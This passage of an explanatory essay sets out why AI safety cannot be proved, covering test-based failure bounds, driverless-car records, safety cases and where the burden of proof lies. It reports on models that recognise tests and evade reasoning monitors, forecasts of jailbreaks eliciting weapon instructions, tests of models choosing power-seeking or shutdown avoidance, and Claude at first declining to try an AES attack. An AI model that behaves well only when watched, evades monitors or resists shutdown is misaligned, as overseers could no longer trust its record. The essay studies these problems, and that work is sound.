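Since proofs cover so little of what a large language model does, its developers rely mostly on tests. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online essay about the remark, Dijkstra knew that this wasn't strictly true and discussed exceptions in the same work. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all proves it correct. Even with infinitely many inputs, a passing test rules out a bug for the input tested.

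That second exception assumes that a program always does the same thing with the same input. Chatbots usually don't, because they choose their words partly at random, so a question that got a harmless answer yesterday may get a harmful one today. Dijkstra's remark therefore applies even more strongly to them. But the remark is about the claim that no input causes a failure. Tests without failure can still support the weaker claim that failures are rarer than some stated rate.

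### The bound after n clean tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. We can therefore look for the p at which the chance of such luck is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

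Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The charity that ran 10,000 tests without a leak can put the rate of leaks below 3 in 10,000. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients had liver failure puts the rate below one in 1,000, so it couldn't rule out a rate of one in 50,000.

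The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of series of n tests would have no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely high rates were before testing.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered a different question, how likely the next use is to fail. He assumed that every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Picture the unknown rate as a mark placed at random on a ruler, and each test as another random mark, which counts as a failure if it lands below the first. If n tests have passed, the mark for the rate is the lowest of n + 1 marks. The next mark is equally likely to take any of n + 2 places in the order, and only the lowest place is a failure. So the chance that the next use fails is

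1/(n + 2)

For the charity, this is one in 10,002, about a third of the bound. The two figures don't conflict, since Laplace's is a best guess and 3/n is a cautious upper limit. But his starting assumption matters when there are few tests. Before any tests, his rule gives a new system a 50% chance of failing, which is far too high for a pocket calculator and may be too low for a rocket.

After a million tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in a million. If people use the system a billion times a day, that limit allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Laplace's estimate would be about 1,000, and the true number may be zero. To be 95% confident of less than one failure a day on average, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. One failure in n tests raises the 95% limit only from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who reports one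 failure in two million tests has a lower limit than one who reports none in a million.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini discussed a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

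Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an observer has no prior view about the failure rate of such a system, and it has run for t hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure therefore has to watch it run without failure for a billion hours first, which is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

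Previous experience can make up for missing tests, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that experience. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only by believing roughly that before the test. A company may point to its record with earlier products. If it has built eight systems by the same method and all eight were reliable enough, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 90% chance of being reliable enough too, but only if the ninth resembles the others. AI companies would have trouble meeting that condition, since they promote each new model for abilities that earlier ones lacked.

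Testers also can't always reach a low enough failure rate by finding and fixing bugs. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take much longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini report that for one military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so a clean record from before the fix is weak evidence about the program after it. Likewise, if a developer retrains a chatbot every few weeks, its record before each retraining is weak evidence about how it will behave afterward.

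Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could establish this independence without the enormous tests that the method was supposed to avoid. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail. Developers who put two filters on a chatbot, each of which misses one attack in a thousand, face the same objection if they claim that only one attack in a million will get past both.

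Engineers continued to use statistical testing despite these results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends it for validating software at the most demanding safety level, although it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Miles without a driver

Driverless cars are a good example of an AI system with a long public record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n bound, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to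 cover that distance.

A record with no deaths is the easiest case. If the cars do sometimes kill someone but are 20% safer than human drivers, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. If they are only 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles. Less serious outcomes take much less driving to test because they are more common. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars to be safe before sale by test-driving alone, and recommended other methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

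A decade later, Waymo has driven nearly that far by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, or about 3 instead of 58. An independent study covering about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

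Evidence about common outcomes came early, as one would expect from Kalra and Paddock's figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a comparison after 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Waymo now reports an 82% reduction after nearly forty times the distance. Deaths are still harder to assess. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have killed only about three people over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a firm comparison. In its main comparison, Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, which provides enough cases to analyze but doesn't show whether deaths alone have fallen as much.

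This evidence is strong, but most of it exists only because people let the cars carry passengers without it. It also covers only the conditions the cars drove in. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore provides very little evidence about how safely they would drive on a snowy mountain pass.

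### Tests that differ from use

The 3/n bound assumes that testers draw their tests from the same mix of situations as later use, and doubt about that can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a developer has run a million tests without a failure, but there is a 1% chance that the tests were so unlike real use that the true failure rate is one in 100. That doubt adds one expected failure per 10,000 uses, more than thirty times the bound of three in a million. Running another million tests of the same kind would not reduce it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that engineers should treat their confidence in claims about dependability formally, because they can rarely be certain of them.

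Developers can make tests more realistic by reusing real requests. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra partly on challenging requests that users had sent to its products and on attacks by people it had asked to find weaknesses. Such tests are harder than ordinary use, so a good result on them is more reassuring than the same result on easy questions. But users sent those requests to older models. When a new model can run a company's accounts for a week, people will ask it to do that, and developers will have few earlier requests of that kind to use in tests.

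Tests of AI systems are often not independent either. If the charity's 10,000 tests are 50 questions, each reworded 200 times, and the agent treats every version of a question alike, the charity has in effect run 50 tests. The bound is then 3/50, or 6%, instead of 0.03%. This is a risk when an AI model writes the questions, because a model given the same instructions tends to produce many similar ones.

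The number of tests matters even when a company reports a perfect score. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a failure rate of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement. But 0 failures in 100 attempts would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%, and 0 in 10,000 with a rate of 0.03%. A model that runs millions of tasks could do a lot of damage at either rate.

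### Systems that recognize tests

Some systems, unlike bridges, behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. The test results were accurate, but they gave regulators almost no information about the cars' emissions on the road.

Language models can recognize tests without being programmed to do so, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested, and that it told the researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's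 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a technical report from November 2026, found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the card, also notes its finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model may recognize that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. But if it would behave well in tests whether or not it was safe, even a long record of tests without failure is no evidence that it is safe.

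Discarding every test that the model recognized probably wouldn't solve this. The smaller sample would matter little. If the model recognized 41.1% of a million clean tests, 589,000 would be left, and the bound would rise only from 3 to about 5 in a million. But the tester probably couldn't identify every recognized test, because a model may recognize one without writing anything about it. Recognition is also unlikely to affect all kinds of test equally. The tests that look most artificial are probably those that offer the model a chance to do something dramatic, such as copying itself to another computer, so the tester would be discarding much of the evidence about the worst behavior.

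Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that people should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, the failures that remain and the limits of monitoring.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A count of failures leaves out near misses. A model may refuse a request for instructions to make a poison gas, then comply once when a tester sends the same request 500 more times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given request produces a given behavior the request's elicitation probability. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of tests to forecast the highest among many more requests.

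They found that the highest probabilities grow in a fairly regular way. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are positive constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test set. With k at about 0.3, for example, the number of zeros in the probability halves whenever the number of requests grows tenfold:

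| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no failure and might report a clean record. From the pattern in the first three rows, the developer could have predicted that 100,000 requests would likely include one that causes a failure about a third of the time.

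To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts for four models, then compared the forecasts with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test results.

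They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere when a developer's standing instructions gave it a job such as health assistant. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model with real tools may act differently from how it answers.

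In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale word. In 75% of cases, their method correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

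The experiments also showed that many tiny risks can add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, though no single request looks dangerous.

This method yields much more information from a test than counting failures does, but it produces a forecast rather than a bound. A factor of ten can decide whether a product is acceptable. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the tests. Butler and Finelli's warning applies to anyone who extends them further, since a model of failures that is accurate where failures are common may be wrong where they are very rare. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would come from the same mix as the tests, and didn't study attackers who change their requests after seeing the answers.

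### A clean record that ended

Attackers choose inputs that cause failures, so a low failure rate among ordinary users is little protection against them. Cryptographers therefore test a new design by inviting experts to break it. HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages that was designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years without finding a serious weakness.

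Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how that record ended. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics and effectively halves the length of the keys. Breaking the smallest version should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps, but takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. According to The Hacker News (2026), a server with 96 processor cores can be expected to recover a key in three hours and 42 minutes. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and no one had put HAWK into use. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

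The two years of review were evidence, because experts often do find flaws this way. Anthropic mentions SIKE, another candidate for a government standard, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. But reviewers with the same training and methods are likely to miss the same things. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, HAWK would have had even odds of lasting two more years after two without a failure, but the rule assumes a constant failure rate. HAWK's rate rose sharply when a new kind of attacker arrived. The same could happen to a chatbot's safeguards if attackers start using AI models that are better at finding weaknesses than the people who tested the safeguards.

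A clean record can also discourage people, or AI systems, from looking for failures. This happened when Anthropic researchers asked Claude to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher that the US government adopted in 2001. At first Claude would not engage with the problem, and it explained in one message that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. A researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so "don't try". After several more prompts and days of work, Claude found a way to make an attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to use and doesn't break the full cipher. Claude's earlier messages could have passed for another failed attempt to break AES, but they were hardly evidence of its strength, because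 Claude had barely searched.

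## What developers offer in place of proof

Developers can't prove that a large language model is safe for every input, and passing every test they run supports only a limited claim. Some have therefore begun to write safety cases, as engineers of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have done for decades.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case makes a bounded claim, offers evidence for it, argues from the evidence to the claim, and lists the doubts that would defeat the argument. Suppose the charity puts a filter between its AI agent and the mail server to block any message that contains a donor's home address. Its safety case might run as follows:

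- The claim is that, while staff use the agent for office work over the next year, fewer than one request in 100,000 will make it send an address to an outsider.
- The evidence is that the agent tried to send an address in none of 10,000 tests, and that the filter blocked all 300 messages with addresses that testers sent through it.
- The argument is that, by the 3/n bound, the agent tries to send an address in at most 3 requests out of 10,000, and the filter misses at most 1 address in 100. Multiplying these gives 3 leaks per million requests.
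- The doubts are that staff may make requests unlike the tests, that the agent may write an address in a form the filter doesn't recognize, and that someone may switch the filter off.

The bounded claim could be true even if some input gets an address past both the agent and the filter, as long as staff hardly ever type it. The charity can also work on the doubts one at a time. For example, it might prove that every email passes through the filter, since the routing code is small and has an exact specification.

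Real cases are much longer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the part about misaligned models (models with goals their developers didn't intend) rests on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The seventh claim is that its threat modeling, the work of identifying how a catastrophe could happen, is sufficient. That is nearly a universal statement, because it is false if Anthropic has missed even one important route to catastrophe.

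### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

The simplest safety cases argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Suppose a company claims that, for the six months after it releases a chatbot, nobody without security training will be able to use it to break into a well-defended hospital network. The company might argue:

1. Breaking into such a network requires finding a flaw that nobody has fixed, writing a program to exploit it and avoiding detection.
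2. A model that could guide an untrained person through all this could also complete at least one of 40 easier tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw in an old program.
3. Testers gave the model each task 50 times, and it never succeeded.
4. So no one can get the model to complete any of these tasks.
5. So no untrained person can use it to break into the network.

The universal statement returns at step 4. The tests show only that the model failed with the methods the testers used. Someone else might succeed by wording the request differently, giving the model better tools or training it a little more. If A(m) means "method m gets the model to complete one of the tasks", step 4 is:

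∀m ¬A(m), "no method gets the model to complete any of the tasks"

Testers sometimes overlook basic techniques. Anthropic (2026) admits, on the web page where it records changes to its safety policy, that some of its tests before October 2024 left out methods such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

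The company can make step 4 easier to support by limiting it to methods that an attacker could plausibly find within the six months. It can also measure how good its testers are. Suppose researchers train 20 models to do the tasks only when someone types a password, and the testers get 19 of them to do the tasks without it. The testers would probably have found the same ability in the chatbot if the chatbot had it. But an ability that nobody planted may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

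The six-month limit makes sense only if the company runs the chatbot on its own computers and can withdraw it when somebody discovers a new method. If it publishes the model's parameters, people can keep trying for years, and the argument has to cover methods nobody has invented yet.

### Two rules for inconclusive tests

Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are often inconclusive. A company can decide in advance to add strong safeguards only once someone has demonstrated the danger, or to apply them until it has ruled the danger out. Both rules lead to the same decision when the results are clear, but only the second requires the safeguards when the tests are inconclusive.

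Anthropic applied the cautious rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. It had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, but applied them anyway. They included filters that check requests and answers for help with such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, to slow down anyone trying to steal the model.

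OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and carry out tasks. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology was the ability to help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It had no definite evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as High as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

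In both cases the company failed to prove a negative and released the product anyway. As a result, it used some extra computing power, and its filters blocked some harmless requests by mistake. The complaint that nobody can prove a negative is therefore much weaker against this rule than against a ban on every model not proved safe.

If ruling out a danger meant proving it impossible, even harmless software would need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic accepted evidence short of proof when it concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them and that Claude Opus 4 didn't need even stronger ones. Such conclusions have become harder to reach. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*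 that OpenAI was already assuming that its new models could pose a high risk.

A developer who makes that assumption can no longer rely on the model's weakness and has to argue that the safeguards work. The developer can't argue that they will stop every attack. When Anthropic introduced the filters for Claude Opus 4, it expected people to find new ways around them, and it based its case partly on detecting new attacks and responding quickly.

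### What the companies' rules require now

Anthropic's current rules are looser than those of 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In 2024 Anthropic also began requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

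Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what every leading developer should do from what Anthropic promises to do. It says every developer whose models reach a threshold should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow, for instance that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

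Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It will delay development for lack of a strong safety argument in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it must then match their precautions.

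Outside those two situations, Anthropic still has to explain itself, but it has mostly dropped the consequence for failing to make a convincing case. It can still stop voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

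Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI still doesn't release a model with High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, the same condition applies during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's model Astra became the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

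Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rules the company has since adopted. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

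### The affirmative safety proposal

These documents resemble what Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in *Affirmative safety*, which would require developers to show that risks stay below a regulator's limits. A developer could use evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how it was trained. It would also have to show that its organization is competent, for instance that it protects its secrets and can respond to an emergency.

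Companies have adopted the form of this proposal and much of the evidence, but they set their own thresholds instead of using an outside limit, and they usually state the remaining risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), a trial run for Anthropic's later reports, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Readers can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a million, so they can't compare it with a limit.

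OpenAI has recently moved closer to the idea of shared limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal that all developers agree on a series of thresholds and each show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next one. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass the check.

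### Objections to safety cases

Critics object that the developer both writes the case for its system's safety and judges it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the company's safety policy decide whether a risk report is adequate. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Supporters can reply that nobody else knows the system well enough to write the case, and that outsiders can still check it.

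How well outsiders can check a case depends on their access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore has to trust METR about that evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has begun to let METR and three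 other organizations work on its premises.

A safety case can also persuade people without being sound. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork and had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years.

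A long list of claims can hide how much they depend on each other. Anthropic's August report gives four reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Suppose each would miss a dangerous model half the time. If they are independent, all four would miss it one time in 16. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it might be observed, all four would miss it half the time.

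The case may also rely on a safeguard that isn't always switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example.

The usual remedy is to have someone try to find flaws in the case, and this sometimes works. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The reviewers had asked more than two dozen questions and read five passages that the public couldn't see. Unlike a bare assurance that the model is safe, a case that states its claims and evidence separately gives reviewers specific points to reject.

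The hardest objection to answer is that companies set the thresholds by judgment and can move them. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them. Since May 2026, a model reaches it only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web notes that, by Anthropic's account, its models may significantly help people make such weapons but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording fits the danger better. That may be true, but a company that changes a threshold when its models are near the old one needs much better reasons than one that changes it years ahead.

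Even a threshold with a number in it requires judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. If a measure combining computing power and efficiency would otherwise have grown ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows roughly 81-fold. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without that help. In its August report, Anthropic judged that its research was not yet twice as fast. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July.

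Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

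## Where the burden should rest if safety cannot be proved

A safety case is less than a proof, and people disagree about what should follow when a proof isn't possible. Some conclude that critics must show an AI system to be dangerous, others that nobody may release it. A more moderate view is that the developer should have the burden of proof but shouldn't need certainty to meet it. All three views rest on the claim that nobody can prove the system safe. That claim is true of a large language model if "prove" means deduce and "safe" means that no input ever leads to harm, but it isn't true of a small program with an exact specification, such as the one that limits the charity's emails.

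### Two arguments that accept only certainty

Ng's remark about proving a negative suggests an argument for putting the burden on critics, though he didn't spell it out:

1. Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe.
2. Nobody should have to do the impossible.
3. So developers should not have to prove that their models are safe.
4. So critics have to prove that the models are dangerous.

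Step 2 is right about duties, but a condition for getting permission is not a duty. A blind man can't pass the eyesight test for a driving license, but that doesn't make the test unfair to him, since he doesn't have to drive. Similarly, no company has to release a model. If a law made proof of safety a condition of release, the best objection would be that the public would lose useful systems, not that the law demanded the impossible.

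Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The first three steps concern the standard of proof, but step 4 shifts the burden of proof without a reason. Suppose an athletics club admits only people who can run 100 meters in five seconds. Since nobody can, the club should allow more time. It would be odd to instead admit every applicant the coaches can't prove is slow.

The argument is also self-defeating if critics have to meet the same standard. A critic can prove that some input makes a model do harm by producing the input. But before a catastrophe happens, nobody can prove with certainty that releasing a model will lead to one, so by step 2, critics wouldn't have to prove this either.

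The argument against release is shorter:

1. Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe.
2. Nobody may release a system without first proving it safe.
3. So nobody may release a large language model.

The conclusion follows, but step 2 would also ban bread, since people sometimes choke on it. A supporter could limit step 2 to systems that might kill thousands of people. That is more reasonable, but it would still ban a dam above a town, because engineers can't prove that the dam will never burst, even though the town might flood without it.

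Both arguments treat any evidence short of certainty as worthless. Suppose one company tests its agent for an afternoon, while another runs ten million realistic tests and lets outsiders attack its agent for a year. Under the first argument, both companies may release their agents unless a critic proves them dangerous, and under the second argument, neither may. The second company's extra work makes no difference under either argument, which is a good reason to reject the assumption that only certainty counts.

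Without that assumption, a third argument becomes available:

1. Nobody can prove with certainty that a large language model is safe, but evidence can make its safety more or less probable.
2. Someone has to decide whether to allow its release before the evidence is conclusive, and needs a rule for doubtful cases.
3. Developers are the right people to supply the evidence and to wait if it is inadequate.
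4. So developers should have to show that their models are safe, to a standard below certainty.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but Step 3 needs reasons. The existence rule can't supply them because it assigns the burden differently for different claims about safety.

### Impossible proofs in law

Lawyers call a demand for an impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. A traditional example is proving ownership of land. A buyer owned the land only if the seller had owned it, and the seller only if the previous seller had, so the buyer might have had to prove every sale back to the first owner. Roman law avoided this by treating people who had held land in good faith for a set period as its owners, which changed what they had to prove.

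Courts can also shift the burden or give the party who bears it more rights to evidence. Suppose a company has patented a process for making a dye, and a rival starts selling the same dye. The patent holder can't tell from the dye which process the rival used. A court can presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows otherwise, or it can let the patent holder inspect the rival's records.

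The first remedy, shifting the burden of proof, works in the patent case because the rival knows which process it uses and can easily show it. Critics of an AI company usually can't see its internal tests or unreleased models. So although developers can't prove that their models are safe, shifting the burden to critics could replace one nearly impossible proof with another.

More rights of access would help outsiders. The *FRONTIER Act* would require the largest developers to give a licensed outside verifier access to their unredacted records, staff and systems. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. A regulator can also use the Roman remedy and ask a developer to show that a risk is below some limit, instead of asking for proof that no harm will ever occur.

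### Reasons for putting the burden on developers

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often point out that developers hold the evidence. By itself, this supports only a duty to share the evidence, because an inspector with full access could read the same files. But some of the evidence doesn't exist until somebody runs the tests. If critics bear the burden, a company benefits from never testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon, because critics then have less evidence to find. The missing tests count against the company if it bears the burden instead. This is probably the best reason for step 3.

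Developers create the risk and profit from it, while strangers may suffer most of the harm. That is a good reason to make developers pay for tests and compensate victims, but a weaker reason to give them the burden of proof, since the public also gains from useful models and loses if their release is delayed. Compensation cannot replace checks before release if the harm could far exceed what the company could pay.

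The third reason is that some mistakes are irreversible. A regulator who wrongly holds back a model can approve it next month, but nobody can undo a pandemic. We can calculate how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and D the loss from holding it back if it is safe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

p × H < (1 − p) × D

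which is the same as

p < D ÷ (D + H)

If the harm would be 999 times as great as the loss from delay, the company should release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below one in 1,000. If the harm would be only a quarter as great, as it might be with an app that suggests recipes, it should release the model unless that chance is above 80%.

The formula sets the standard of proof and also affects who should bear the burden. When the limit is one in 1,000, a model that people know little about will usually exceed it, so it makes sense to wait until the developer supplies evidence, whereas with a limit of 80% it makes sense to go ahead until someone finds a problem. The harm from delay can also be irreversible. If a model would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner, some patients will die waiting, and D has to include those deaths.

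### Reasons for putting the burden on critics

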